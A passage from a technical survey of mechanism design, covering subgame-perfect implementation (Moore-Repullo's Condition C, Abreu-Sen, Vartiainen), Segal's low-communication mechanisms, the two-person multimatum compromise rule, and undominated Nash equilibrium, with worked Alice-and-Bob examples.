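In state L, Alice would choose y at the last stage. Bob would therefore get 3 from challenging and 1 from agreeing, so he would challenge if Alice announced C. Alice would then end up with 1, whereas she gets 2 by announcing L, so she announces L and the outcome is f(L).

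Alice would like to announce C in both states without being challenged. Bob's challenge is in effect a bet on her final choice, and he wins it only if her announcement was false. Her final choice is reliable because nothing else depends on it. The outcome y must also be worse for Alice than f(L), because if she preferred y, she would lie in state L and welcome the challenge.

The rule is not monotonic. When the state changes from C to L, f(C) does not fall in anyone's ranking, because Alice ranks it first in both states and Bob's ranking does not change, yet the rule no longer selects it. Therefore no mechanism can implement the rule in Nash equilibrium, including the one just described. The next table shows why that mechanism fails in state L, with Alice's payoff listed first.

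| Alice's plan | Bob plans to agree | Bob plans to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Announce L | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Announce C, then choose x | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Announce C, then choose y | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

Suppose that in state L Alice announces C and plans to choose x if Bob challenges, and Bob agrees. This is a Nash equilibrium with outcome f(C), because Alice gets her highest payoff and Bob gets 1, whereas he would get 0 by challenging. The equilibrium depends on Alice's threat to choose x, which she would not carry out. If Bob did challenge, x would give her 0 and y would give her 1, so she would choose y.

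With these payoffs, state C also has an equilibrium that depends on an empty threat. If Bob plans to challenge an announcement of C, Alice does best to announce L, and neither can gain by changing plans, so the outcome is f(L). But if Alice did announce C, Bob would not want to challenge, since she would then choose x and leave him with 0. Subgame perfection eliminates both equilibria.

The mechanism relies on the strong assumption that Bob is sure of the state and of how Alice will respond to it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that if the rule is not monotonic, even arbitrarily small doubts about the state can bring back unwanted equilibria. Experimenters have tested how such mechanisms perform with real people.

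### A chain of outcomes

In Maskin's mechanism, the disputed outcome must be in the test pair. Here the test pair is x and y, and f(C) is neither. Bob's preference for f(C) over x connects f(C) to the pair, and it means he has no reason to challenge when the state really is C. Moore and Repullo show that any rule implementable in subgame-perfect equilibrium must allow connections of this kind, a requirement they call Condition C (unrelated to state C).

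Take any states θ and θ′ and any outcome a that is in F(θ) but not in F(θ′). Condition C requires a finite chain of outcomes

a = a₀, a₁, …, aₘ = x, aₘ₊₁ = y

and participants j(0), j(1), …, j(m) such that

- in state θ, participant j(k) finds aₖ at least as good as aₖ₊₁, for every k from 0 to m − 1;
- participant j(m) finds x at least as good as y in state θ, but strictly prefers y to x in state θ′.

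The length of the chains must also be bounded. If m = 0, then x = a and the condition is Maskin monotonicity.

In the example, the chain from f(C) is f(C), x, y. Bob supplies the first link and Alice is the test agent. The chain from f(L) is f(L), y, x. Alice fills both roles here because in state L she prefers f(L) to y and y to x, while in state C she prefers x to y.

To see why every stage mechanism needs such chains, suppose a stage mechanism implements F, and take an equilibrium that leads to a in state θ. The same plans cannot form an equilibrium in state θ′, because a is no longer acceptable there. They could fail to be an equilibrium in two ways.

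One possibility is that the plans for the later stages are still an equilibrium in θ′, but someone now gains by changing their opening move. They would get some outcome y, which they prefer to a in θ′ but did not in θ. So a and y are a test pair, which completes the chain.

The other possibility is that the equilibrium outcome of a later subgame has changed. In θ, some agent could have moved play into that subgame, which would have led to an outcome a₁. The agent did not, and so must have found a at least as good as a₁. This comparison is the first link. The same argument then applies to why a₁ is no longer an equilibrium outcome of its subgame. Because the mechanism has a finite number of stages, repeating the argument must eventually lead to a test pair.

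A one-stage mechanism has no later subgames, so the test pair has to include the outcome a. With additional stages, the designer can look for a preference reversal between two other outcomes.

### The general mechanism

With three or more participants, Moore and Repullo build a mechanism that works for any correspondence F with suitable chains. For each a that is acceptable in θ but not in θ′, the designer selects one chain in advance and publishes it with the rules. (If a is itself in the test pair, the designer lists it twice, so that there is always at least one further stage.)

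At the opening stage, each participant reports a state, an outcome that is acceptable in that state, and a non-negative integer. What follows depends on how far the reports agree:

- If everyone reports the same θ and a, the outcome is a.
- If everyone but one participant reports θ and a, and the dissenter reports θ′, the outcome is usually still a. Play moves to a further stage only if a is not acceptable in θ′ and the dissenter is j(0), the person at the start of the chain from a for θ and θ′.
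- In all other cases, whoever names the highest integer chooses the outcome.

A dissenter must therefore name a state in which the others' proposal would be wrong, and must be the right person to object. Maskin's mechanism resolves a lone dissent immediately, whereas here it only leads to a further stage.

At each further stage k, each participant either raises a flag or names a non-negative integer. If all, or all but one, raise flags, the participant who brought play to this stage, j(k − 1), chooses any outcome. If all, or all but one, name zero, the result depends on j(k)'s message. If j(k) also named zero, the outcome is aₖ. Otherwise, play moves to the next stage or, at the last stage, ends with y. Any other combination of messages starts an integer game.

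Suppose the participants have all reported a false state θ, and j(0) dissents by reporting the true state, θ′. At the last stage, the test agent prefers y to x and so will not name zero. The only equilibrium at that stage is then for everyone to raise a flag, which lets the previous person in the chain choose the outcome. Expecting this, that person will not name zero at the stage before. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the first of the further stages, where everyone raises a flag and j(0) gets their favourite outcome, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

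If the common report was true, there is an equilibrium in which everyone names zero at every further stage. A false dissent would then lead to a₁, which is no better for j(0) than a, so nobody dissents.

A true report is safe only if the participants expect one another to name zero. When everyone else raises a flag, one person cannot change the result, so raising flags is an equilibrium even after a false dissent, and it gives the dissenter their favourite outcome. The mechanism still achieves full implementation, but it does not help the participants coordinate on zero.

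A correspondence adds a second coordination problem, because the participants must name the same acceptable outcome before anyone has moved. Ogaku (2025), in *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu*, points out that the general mechanism is not designed to prevent failures at this step, although any acceptable outcome can prevail once people have settled on it.

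Moore and Repullo acknowledge that in their general mechanisms people move simultaneously at each stage and the sets of messages are "unconvincingly rich". These mechanisms are meant to show "what is possible, not what is realistic". They consider the sequential C/L mechanism, which has three short moves, much closer to something people could use.

### Why three stages are enough when there is money

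Chains could be long, but they are short when there is a divisible private good, such as money, that everyone wants more of and that the designer can redistribute freely. Moore and Repullo call this an "economic environment" and add some mild assumptions. The rule must leave everyone with some of the good, and for any two states, somebody must rank two such outcomes differently.

Suppose a is acceptable in θ but not in θ′, and let x and y be a test pair. There are three cases:

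- **The pair includes a.** The chain is a, y, and Maskin's one-stage mechanism could use it too.
- **The pair does not include a, but somebody finds a at least as good as x in θ.** That person links a to x, and the chain is a, x, y. The chain f(C), x, y is of this kind.
- **Everybody strictly prefers x to a in θ.** Nobody can link a to x directly. The designer inserts an efficient outcome b, meaning one that nobody can improve on for themselves without making someone else worse off. Because people compete for the private good, there is such a b that somebody finds no better than a. And because b is efficient, x cannot be better for everyone, so there is somebody who prefers b to x. The chain is a, b, x, y.

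The longest chain needs two further stages after the opening one, which makes three in total.

The private good also helps prove that false reports cannot be equilibria. Moore and Repullo require that no two participants share a favourite outcome and that no outcome in a chain be anyone's favourite. With a private good such as money, both requirements hold, because each person's favourite outcome gives them all of it and the chains use only outcomes that leave everyone some. With three or more participants, every rule that meets the assumptions is therefore implementable, including single-valued rules and rules that are far from monotonic.

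The assumption that the reversal involves available outcomes is more restrictive than it looks. Moore and Repullo apply their result to the rule that selects competitive-market allocations, which can fail to be monotonic when somebody consumes none of a good. Bochet (2003), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence*, gives an example with two traders who each start with 2 units of each of two goods. In one state the first trader values units of the second good less after the fourth, and in the other state the trader values every unit of it equally. Only 4 units exist, so the trader ranks the available outcomes identically in the two states. The market allocation that gives this trader all 4 units is an equilibrium in the first state but not in the second, where the trader would like to buy a fifth. Because the rankings are identical, there is no test pair among the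 available outcomes, and therefore no chain. Bochet shows that the difficulty disappears if indifference curves have no kinks, because a change in preferences that affects the market equilibrium then also changes how the trader ranks nearby available outcomes.

### Closing the gap for voting rules

Condition C is necessary, and Moore and Repullo's stronger version of it is sufficient, but many voting problems lie between the two. Voters often share a favourite, and there may be no money. Abreu and Sen (1990), in *Subgame perfect implementation: A necessary and almost sufficient condition*, tightened the requirement on chains. Let B be the set of outcomes that the mechanism can produce. Their Condition α adds two clauses to Condition C:

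- In state θ′, no aₖ in the chain, from a to x, is the favourite of participant j(k) within B.
- If y is the favourite in θ′ of everyone except the test agent, then either m = 0 or the test agent is not also the person just before the end of the chain.

Condition α is necessary for subgame-perfect implementation. With at least three participants, Condition α and no veto power are together sufficient. The theorem parallels Maskin's, with Condition α in place of monotonicity.

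Under the first clause, a person will not leave an outcome if they could not possibly do better. Its effect is easiest to see with plurality rule. In the seven-voter example of the previous section, two voters change their ranking from c > b > a to b > c > a, and the winner changes from a to b. A stage mechanism can handle this particular case. A voter who ranks b > a > c links a to c, and a voter whose ranking changes is the test agent for c and b.

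Now let the two voters in the middle rank b > c > a instead. Three voters put a first, and the other four always put it last. The counts of first places are the same as before, so the winner again changes from a to b. But no voter can start a chain from a. The three who rank it first gain nothing by leaving it. The other four preferred every other outcome to a even before the change, so if any of them had been able to reach one, a would not have been an equilibrium outcome then. Plurality rule is therefore not implementable in subgame-perfect equilibrium when these rankings can occur.

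Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation: A full characterization*, found the exact condition for three or more participants. The rule must accept any outcome in B that everybody ranks first, and it must satisfy a slightly stronger version of Condition α. The added clause covers cases in which only one person could want to upset an equilibrium and the best outcome that person can reach is everyone else's favourite. That outcome will be an equilibrium, so the rule must accept it. If all rankings are strict, neither this clause nor the second of Abreu and Sen's makes a difference.

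One of Vartiainen's examples uses the Borda rule with three voters, five outcomes and only two possible states:

| Rank | Voters 1 and 2, both states | Voter 3, state θ | Voter 3, state θ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a | e | b |
| 2nd | b | c | c |
| 3rd | c | b | e |
| 4th | d | a | a |
| 5th | e | d | d |

With 5 points for a first place and 1 for a last, a beats b by 12 to 11 in θ, but b beats a by 13 to 12 in θ′. Only d is below a in voter 3's ranking in either state, so the rule is not monotonic. It also violates no veto power, because two of the three voters rank a first in θ′. But a, d, e and b form a chain, in that order. Voter 3 prefers a to d, voter 1 prefers d to e, and voter 3 prefers e to b in θ but b to e in θ′. Vartiainen's conditions hold, so a stage mechanism can implement the rule.

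This success depends on having so few states. Vartiainen reports that when all strict rankings are possible, no scoring rule (a rule that awards points by rank, such as plurality or Borda) is implementable in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if the mechanism can use lotteries. Plurality rule with a runoff is implementable if lotteries are available. The obstacle with lotteries is a group of voters who rank a last in θ while everyone else ranks it first in θ′. If a wins a runoff in θ although such a group ranks it last, the other voters must be at least half of the total, so a cannot lose in θ′, where they all rank it first.

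### Two participants

With only two people, the designer again cannot tell which one is dissenting. Moore and Repullo's general solution requires a bad outcome that both people like less than anything in the chains. They get this outcome unless they both name the same outcome and it is acceptable under both reports. To challenge, a person must therefore name the same outcome as the other person and announce a positive integer, which gives them the right to name a different state.

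Moore and Repullo apply the mechanism to two people who share the returns of a risky project. How much one should pay the other depends on what each has earned, which a court cannot observe. Both always want more money, so their choices between guaranteed payments reveal nothing about their earnings. But if people become more cautious about risk as they become poorer, as is usually assumed, their choices between risky payments reveal how much they have earned. The test pair therefore consists of two lotteries, and the bad outcome is a payment so uncertain that both would hate it.

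Much less is known without such a threat. *Compromise by "multimatum"* studies a two-person rule that does not meet Moore and Repullo's sufficient condition but can still be implemented in stages, and it describes the general two-person problem as open.

A much simpler mechanism is available if the two people can pay each other. Maskin and Sjostrom assume that a person's payoff is the value they place on the decision plus the money they receive, and that these values and the rule's payments are bounded. For each pair of states, the designer chooses a test agent and a test pair of options, each consisting of a decision and a payment.

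1. Both people report a state at the same time. If both report θ, the outcome is f(θ).
2. If they disagree, the test agent for the two reported states chooses from the test pair and pays a fine z whatever the choice. If the choice confirms the other person's report, the other person receives a bonus r. If it confirms the test agent's own report, the other person pays z as well.

The test agent pays the same fine for either option, so the fine does not distort the choice.

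To see how large z and r must be, suppose that all payoffs from the rule and from the test pair, before fines and bonuses, lie between −K and K. If z is greater than 2K, a test agent who disagrees ends up with less than −K and would do better by matching the other person's report, whatever it is, so disagreement cannot be an equilibrium. The same fine deters the other person from challenging a true report. If r is greater than 2K, a shared lie cannot be an equilibrium, because the person who is not the test agent can report the true state and get more than K. If no outsider helps fund the bonus, z must be at least r plus any money that the chosen option pays to the test agent.

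These limits are sufficient, and a small example shows why the sums may have to be large. Alice values a bridge at either 10 or 4, and Bob values it at 5. Building it costs nothing. The rule is to always build the bridge and have Alice pay Bob 6 if her value is high and 2 if it is low. Alice is the test agent, and her options are the bridge with a payment of 7 to an outsider, or no bridge and no payment. She prefers the bridge if her value is high (3 against 0) and no bridge if it is low (−3 against 0).

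Suppose Alice's value is low but she and Bob both report that it is high. Bob gets 11 and Alice gets −2. Alice would like to expose the lie, but as the test agent she pays a fine if she disagrees. So Bob has to expose it, even though he profits from it. If he reports "low", Alice chooses no bridge, and he gets only the bonus. The bonus must therefore be more than 11, and the fine that pays for it must be at least as large as the bonus. With both at 12, the payoffs when Alice's value is low are as follows, with hers first.

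| | Bob reports low | Bob reports high |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports low | 2, 7 | −12, −12 |
| Alice reports high | −12, 12 | −2, 11 |

When Alice's value is low, Bob does better by reporting "low" whatever she reports, so she reports "low" too. When her value is high, he likewise does better by reporting "high". Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium, but both must be able to pay 12 even though only 4 is at stake between them.

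Moore and Repullo's own version with money takes one person at a time. Alice announces her preferences, and Bob either agrees or challenges her by announcing different ones for her. If he agrees, they switch roles. If he challenges, Alice chooses from a test pair and pays a large penalty. Bob receives an equally large reward if her choice supports his announcement and pays the penalty too if it does not. This version requires less knowledge, because only one other person needs to know each participant's preferences. It also handles the penalties better in groups of three or more, where a third participant can receive the money that Alice and Bob both pay after a failed challenge.

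With only two participants, that money has to leave the pair, and they may prefer to cancel the contract and keep it. Maskin and Sjostrom give an example of how such renegotiation can prevent implementation. Alice always ranks a > c > b, while Bob ranks c > a > b in state 1 and b > a > c in state 2. The rule selects a in state 1 and b in state 2. If choices are final, the designer can simply let Bob choose between a and b. But in state 1 both people prefer c to b, so if Bob chooses b they may agree to replace it with c, his favourite. Expecting this, he chooses b in both states. No other mechanism works under that pattern of renegotiation either. Maskin and Sjostrom report that the general possibility results still seem to hold with renegotiation in economic environments with three or more participants.

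## Two simpler stage mechanisms for particular rules

Moore and Repullo's general mechanism must work for every rule that has suitable chains, which is largely why it is so unwieldy. A designer who wants to implement only one rule can take advantage of its particular features. Some rules, such as Pareto efficiency, reject an outcome when some group objects to it. For these rules, a stage mechanism with three or more participants can use much shorter messages. For one kind of compromise between two people, a single offer and counter-offer are enough.

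### Checking an outcome without knowing everyone's preferences

In Maskin's mechanism, every participant reports the preferences of the whole group. With four participants and 1,024 outcomes, each participant would have to report four strict rankings, and each ranking takes about 8,800 bits (yes-or-no answers) to write down.

Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, uses a small auction to explain why people can communicate much less than their full valuations. Alice and Bob each value an object at 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the rule gives it to whoever values it more. Reporting both values takes 4 bits. Suppose instead that somebody who knows the values announces that Bob gets the object at a price of 1. Alice accepts if she values it at 1 or less, and Bob accepts if he values it at 1 or more. If both accept, Bob's value must be at least as high as Alice's, even though they haven't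 revealed their exact values. Both accept this announcement for 6 of the 16 possible pairs of values. Four announcements (prices of 0 and 2 with Alice as the winner, and 1 and 3 with Bob) cover all 16 pairs, so 2 bits are enough.

The price determines the outcomes each person could have instead, which Segal calls their budget set. To verify that *a* is acceptable, we need budget sets large enough that *a* must be acceptable whenever nobody prefers anything in their own set to *a*. How people rank the other outcomes in their sets relative to each other does not matter.

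A Nash equilibrium works in the same way. Participant i's budget set is h(Mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), the outcomes i can bring about by changing messages, and i needs to know only their own preferences to check that none of these is better for them than the equilibrium outcome. Segal (2010), in *Nash implementation with little communication*, concludes that the messages in a one-stage mechanism must carry at least as much information as verification does. The budget sets are needed because the participants are selfish. If they were honest, the designer could ask one of them to name an acceptable outcome, since they all know the state.

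### Intersection monotonicity

Budget sets are the cheapest way to verify some monotonic rules but not others. The dividing line is a stronger condition called intersection monotonicity. Choose one or more possible rankings for each participant, and let T contain every state that combines them. Suppose *a* is acceptable throughout T. The condition requires *a* to be acceptable in θ′ too if

⋂ Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every participant i,

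where the intersection on the left runs over all states θ in T. If T contains a single state, this is Maskin monotonicity.

The additional requirement is that if *a* remains acceptable when *b* overtakes it in Ann's ranking, and also when *c* overtakes it instead, it must remain acceptable when both do. Segal's survey gives an example of a monotonic rule that fails this requirement. With three outcomes and one person, the rule accepts any outcome that is at least as good for her as at least one of the other two, so *a* remains acceptable if either *b* or *c* overtakes it, but not if both do. The least informative proof that *a* is acceptable is then that Ann ranks it above *b* or above *c*, without revealing which, and no budget set can express that.

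Segal's short mechanism requires slightly more: the rule must be "coalitionally unblocked". For each outcome *a* and each group S, such a rule specifies a set β(a, S) of outcomes with which S may block *a*. The rule accepts *a* unless, for some group S, this set contains an outcome that every member of S strictly prefers to *a*. Every such rule is intersection monotonic, and the class includes most of the monotonic rules that economists study.

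| Rule | Who may block an outcome | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Everyone together | Any other outcome |
| Approximate efficiency | Everyone together | Any other outcome, after paying a fixed tax |
| Core | Any group | Whatever the group can achieve by itself |
| Stable matching | Two people, or one alone | A match with each other, or leaving a partner |
| Envy-freeness | Any one person | An allocation that gives them somebody else's share |

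### Settling one objection at a time

Participants can verify an outcome with even less communication if they discuss a budget set only when somebody wants to use it. Segal's mechanism has three stages. Ann, Ben and Cleo have special roles, and there can be any number of other participants.

1. Ann, Ben and Cleo each propose an outcome, and all N participants name a number from 1 to N. If the three proposals are the same outcome *a* and every number is 1, play ends with *a*.
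2. If exactly one person departs from this pattern, that person becomes the challenger. The designer announces *a* and the fact that there is a challenge, but not who made it. The challenger names an alternative *b* and a reserve outcome *y*, and the designer announces only *b*.
3. Ann, Ben and Cleo, leaving out the challenger if it is one of them, each list the people who may have *b* instead of *a*. If the lists match, the outcome is *b* when the challenger is on the list and *a* otherwise. If the lists differ, the outcome is *y*.

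If two or more people depart from the pattern at the first stage, the numbers determine a winner, as in a modulo game, and the winner can choose any outcome.

Ann, Ben and Cleo could protect a bad proposal if they were allowed to submit empty lists, so the designer requires every list to include at least one member of each group that may block *a* with *b*. Under the weak Pareto rule, only the whole group may block, so a list needs only one name. The designer does not reveal the challenger's name, so the people writing the lists cannot deliberately leave that person out.

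Take the rankings used earlier for Maskin's mechanism, in which Ann and Cleo rank *a* > *b* > *c* and Ben ranks *b* > *a* > *c*. Suppose all three propose *c*, which is unacceptable because everybody prefers *a*. Each must plan what list to write if somebody challenges with *a*. If they all plan to write "Cleo", she can challenge with *a* and get it. Anyone else they all planned to name could do the same, because all three prefer *a* to *c*. If their plans differ, somebody can challenge with *a*, expose the difference and get *a* as the reserve outcome.

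Now suppose they all propose *a* and plan to list everyone who truly finds a given alternative no better than *a*. They would list Ann and Cleo against *b*. Ben prefers *b* to *a*, but he is not on the list, so he gains nothing by challenging.

The general proof has the same structure. Suppose everyone agrees on an outcome that some group may block, and the lists match for every possible challenge. Then at least one member of that group is on the relevant list and can gain by challenging. If the lists differ for some challenge, everyone except perhaps one person can exploit the difference to obtain their favourite outcome, so the no-veto-power condition makes any equilibrium outcome acceptable, as in Maskin's proof. The same conclusion holds for equilibria in which somebody challenges, because everyone except perhaps the challenger can start and win the modulo game.

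Unlike Moore and Repullo, Segal uses stages without subgame perfection. Participants don't learn who challenged, so there are no later subgames where subgame perfection could apply. The mechanism therefore can't implement non-monotonic rules.

### What the short messages save

The participants describe at most five outcomes in any play: three proposals, one challenge and one reserve. Naming one of X outcomes takes log₂ X bits, and the numbers from the first stage take N log₂ N bits, with each logarithm rounded up. Three lists with a yes or no for each person take another 3N bits. Segal bounds the total for the numbers and lists by 4N log₂ N. With four participants, that total is 8 + 12 = 20 bits, and the bound is 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

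For the weak Pareto rule, when every ranking is possible, full verification must be able to assign each outcome other than *a* to any one person's budget set, which takes log₂ X + (X − 1) log₂ N bits. Segal constructs a one-stage mechanism that comes close to this minimum, in which two participants describe the budget sets and everybody names an outcome and a number. With four participants, the numbers of bits required are as follows.

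| Number of outcomes | Stage mechanism, at most | Any one-stage mechanism, at least | Segal's one-stage mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52 | 34 | 92 |
| 1,024 | 82 | 2,056 | 4,160 |
| 1,048,576 | 132 | 2,097,170 | 4,194,428 |

For a club with 16 possible venues, the stages make little difference to how much must be communicated. For large problems, they reduce communication greatly and can even make an infinite requirement finite. Suppose four people divide a good such as land or water and can compensate one another with money. A one-stage mechanism must convey a price for every possible quantity. In the stage mechanism, they only have to settle whether one person may have one alternative, which takes at most 30 real numbers and a few bits. The reduction is smaller where budget sets are easy to describe, as in a standard market with smooth, convex preferences, where a short list of prices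 is enough.

Segal infers that the need to reveal prices comes from scattered information, whereas economists usually justify prices as incentives for selfish people. Here, selfish people who know the state reach an efficient outcome without revealing any supporting prices. When each person knows only their own preferences, play must reveal supporting prices even if everybody is honest.

The bit count leaves out the planning behind what people say. Ann, Ben and Cleo each need a list ready for every possible challenge. In an equilibrium in which nobody challenges, their lists must match for every possible challenge, unless nearly everyone already has their favourite outcome. The true preferences give them an obvious way to match, but a single mistake lets a challenger impose any outcome. Segal's two-stage version has everybody write down their possible objections at the start, which requires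 describing 2N + 3 outcomes instead of five. The mechanism also still includes the modulo game. Segal sets aside the usual criticism of it because the numbers take little communication to send.

The theorem covers only coalitionally unblocked rules that satisfy no veto power, and it requires at least three participants. Envy-freeness can violate no veto power, because an allocation that everyone but Ann ranks first is not envy-free if Ann envies Ben. As with Maskin's mechanism, this problem disappears if everyone wants more of some private good.

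### A compromise rule for two people

With two people, a designer needs a different approach. *Compromise by "multimatum"* starts from a large set of possible policies, such as every number from 0 to 1, and a measure ν of how large any part of that set is. Each person's score for a policy x is the share of all policies that they find no better than x. A compromise is a policy that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible:

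max over x of min{ν(L_Alice(x)), ν(L_Bob(x))}

Suppose Alice's ideal policy is 0 and Bob's is 1, and both prefer policies closer to their ideal. If ν is ordinary length, Alice's score for x is 1 − x and Bob's is x, so the compromise is 1/2.

Now let Bob's ideal move to 1/2 while Alice's preferences stay the same. Policy 1/2 is now Bob's top choice and has not fallen in Alice's ranking, so a monotonic rule would still select it. But Bob's score for a policy x below 1/2 is now 2x, which equals Alice's 1 − x at x = 1/3, where both scores are 2/3. Alice's score at 1/2 is 1/2, so the compromise moves to 1/3. The rule is therefore not Maskin monotonic, and no mechanism implements it in Nash equilibrium.

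The compromise depends heavily on the choice of ν. With ideals at 0 and 1, it is the policy with half the total weight on each side, so if the designer gives half the weight to policies above 0.8, the compromise moves to 0.8. The paper proves that any Pareto optimal policy that is neither person's favourite is a compromise under some measure. Whoever draws up the list of policies also has some power over the result, because even policies that nobody would choose can affect the compromise. In the second example, Alice and Bob both prefer 1/2 to anything above it. If the designer removed the policies above 1/2 and used ordinary length on the rest, the compromise would move from 1/3 to 1/4.

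### One offer and one counter-offer

The multimatum lets each person propose a set of policies, of which the other may choose one:

1. Alice offers a set A₁.
2. Bob either chooses a policy from A₁, which ends play, or rejects the offer and proposes a set A₂ that is at least as large.
3. If Bob rejected her offer, Alice chooses a policy from A₂.

The designer only has to measure the two sets and needs no information about preferences. Without the size requirement, Bob could reject any offer and propose a set containing only his favourite policy.

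In the earlier case where Alice's ideal is 0 and Bob's is 1, Alice will choose the lowest policy in A₂ at the last stage. If A₂ must have size s, Bob's best counter-offer is therefore every policy from 1 − s to 1, and Alice chooses 1 − s. Bob compares that outcome with the highest policy in A₁.

| Alice's offer | Bob's best policy if he accepts | Result if he rejects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
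| 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If Alice offers too little, Bob can make a narrow counter-offer, and if she offers too much, he can find something very good for himself in her set. No other set is better for her, because any set of size s contains policies at or above s, so Bob can always get at least the larger of s and 1 − s, which is never below 1/2.

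For the general argument, let m be each person's score at a compromise, which is the same for both under the paper's assumptions. If Alice's offer is larger than m, Bob can accept it and get a score above m. Alice's score must then be below m, since otherwise the outcome would be at least as good as the compromise for her and better for Bob. If her offer is smaller than m, Bob can reject it and propose nearly all the policies that Alice finds no better than the compromise, leaving the compromise as her only best choice. In both cases, Alice can't do better than m.

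Alice can secure the compromise by offering every policy that Bob finds no better than it. If Bob rejects this offer, he must give Alice a set from which her score is at least m, so his own score can't exceed m. When Bob's ideal policy is 1/2, the offer consists of the policies from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1. Bob likes 1/3 and 2/3 equally, but 2/3 is much worse for Alice. She can prevent him from choosing it by adding one policy slightly above 1/3, such as 0.34, which Bob strictly prefers to both. Adding a single point does not increase the size of the set. The added policy can be as close to 1/3 as she likes, so no equilibrium can lead to 2/3.

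The multimatum fully implements the compromise rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium. If there are several compromises, each arises in some equilibrium, but both people are indifferent among all of them. For example, if Bob's ideal policy is 1/2 and Alice prefers policies farther from 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4 are both compromises, and each person likes them equally.

The mechanism needs neither money nor a bad outcome to use as a threat, and its moves resemble ordinary bargaining. But it implements only one family of rules, for exactly two people, over a continuous set of policies. Indifference must be rare, and for any compromise, each person must prefer some nearby policy, so the theorem does not cover a compromise that is one person's favourite, for example. *Compromise by "multimatum"* describes an extension to larger groups as difficult.

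### No continuous one-stage alternative

*Compromise by "multimatum"* proves that if a continuous mechanism for two people choosing a policy from 0 to 1 implements a Pareto optimal rule in Nash equilibrium, one of them must be a dictator. Continuous means roughly that small changes in messages cause only small changes in the policy. A designer who wants a continuous mechanism without a dictator therefore cannot avoid the stages by choosing another efficient rule. The two-person impossibility result described earlier does not cover this case, because it assumed that every strict ranking of the outcomes was possible, and some rankings are ruled out when preferences over a line must be continuous.

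The older proof had both people rank *a* first and the current outcome x second, but on a line, policies very close to *a* would also be better than x. If the mechanism is continuous and neither person can reach *a* from a given pair of messages, then neither can reach any policy in some small interval around *a*. We can then give both people preferences with a high peak at *a* that lies within that interval and a lower peak at x. Neither can gain by changing messages, although both would rather have *a*, so the equilibrium is inefficient. A mechanism without inefficient equilibria must therefore always let one person or the other obtain *a*, and the rest of the proof proceeds as before. The argument uses preferences with two peaks and covers only continuous mechanisms, so it does not rule out every one-stage mechanism.

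### Anbarci's alternating offers and vetoes

*Noncooperative Foundations of the Area Monotonic Solution* (Anbarci 1993) had already given one procedure for choosing a compromise from a finite list of outcomes. Alice offers one outcome, which Bob accepts or vetoes. If he vetoes it, he offers one of the remaining outcomes, and they continue to take turns. If they veto everything, they get a fixed disagreement outcome.

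Suppose the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, Alice prefers lower numbers, Bob prefers higher ones, and both rank disagreement last. If Alice offers 2 and Bob vetoes it, he must next offer 1 or 3. Alice would accept 1 or veto 3, and the outcome would be 1 either way, so Bob accepts 2. Alice can't do better by offering 1, because Bob would veto it and they would end up with 2.

With a fourth outcome, the list has two compromises, 2 and 3, if we score each outcome by how many outcomes a person finds no better than it. If Alice first offers 2, Bob vetoes it, and they then settle on 3, the middle of the three left. If she offers 3, he accepts. The outcome is 3 when Alice moves first and, by symmetry, 2 when Bob does. Each first mover leads to only one of the two compromises, so the procedure achieves only weak implementation here.

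Anbarci (2006), in *Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution*, compares the offers-and-vetoes procedure with alternate striking, a common method of selecting an arbitrator in which two parties take turns striking names from a panel. Adding bad candidates to the panel can change the result of alternate striking but does not affect the result of offers and vetoes.

Anbarci's procedure approaches the area monotonic solution as the number of outcomes grows, provided the outcomes are spread evenly over the possible pairs of payoffs. Anbarci and Bigelow (1994), in *The area monotonic solution to the cooperative bargaining problem*, define this solution as the point on the efficient frontier where a line from the disagreement payoffs cuts the set of possible payoffs in half. The multimatum's compromise is related, but it measures sets of policies instead of sets of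 payoffs and needs no disagreement outcome.

The multimatum also has a fixed number of moves, whereas offers and vetoes can continue as long as the list lasts. Shortlists can shorten the process on finite lists too. Barberà and Coelho (2022), in *Compromising on compromise rules*, propose three mechanisms with few stages in which one party draws up a shortlist and the other chooses from it, a method already used to appoint Supreme Court justices. The working-paper version (Coelho and Barberà) states that these mechanisms weakly implement the compromise set.

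If we measure sets by counting outcomes, the multimatum would do no better on the list of four. If Alice offers 1 and 2, Bob rejects them and proposes 3 and 4, so she gets 3. If she offers 1, 2 and 3, he accepts and chooses 3. She can't get 2, although it is also a compromise. The exact match in the paper's theorem depends on a continuous range of policies, where either person can adjust an offer by an arbitrarily small amount.

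## Mechanisms that rely on participants avoiding dominated strategies

Stage mechanisms remove unwanted equilibria by ruling out threats that nobody would carry out. A designer can also keep a single stage and assume that people avoid messages they have no good reason to send. A message mᵢ is weakly dominated in state θ if participant i has another message m′ᵢ that is never worse and sometimes better:

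uᵢ(h(m′ᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(h(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θ) for every m₋ᵢ, with a strict inequality for at least one m₋ᵢ.

An undominated Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated message. The seemingly mild assumption that participants avoid such messages greatly enlarges the set of rules that a designer can implement.

### Why dominance is sensitive to more changes in preferences

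This version of Moore and Repullo's example keeps the states C and L, but Alice and Bob hand in complete plans at the same time. The table gives the outcome of each pair of plans and Alice's payoff from it.

| Alice's plan | Bob agrees | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Announce L | f(L): 2 in both states | f(L): 2 in both states |
| Announce C, then choose x | f(C): 3 in both states | x: 1 in C, 0 in L |
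| Announce C, then choose y | f(C): 3 in both states | y: 0 in C, 1 in L |

In state C, it is an equilibrium for Alice to announce C and plan to choose x if Bob challenges, and for Bob to agree. These plans remain a Nash equilibrium in state L, where f(C) is the wrong outcome. But Alice now prefers y to x, so her plan is weakly dominated by planning to choose y, which does equally well if Bob agrees and better if he challenges.

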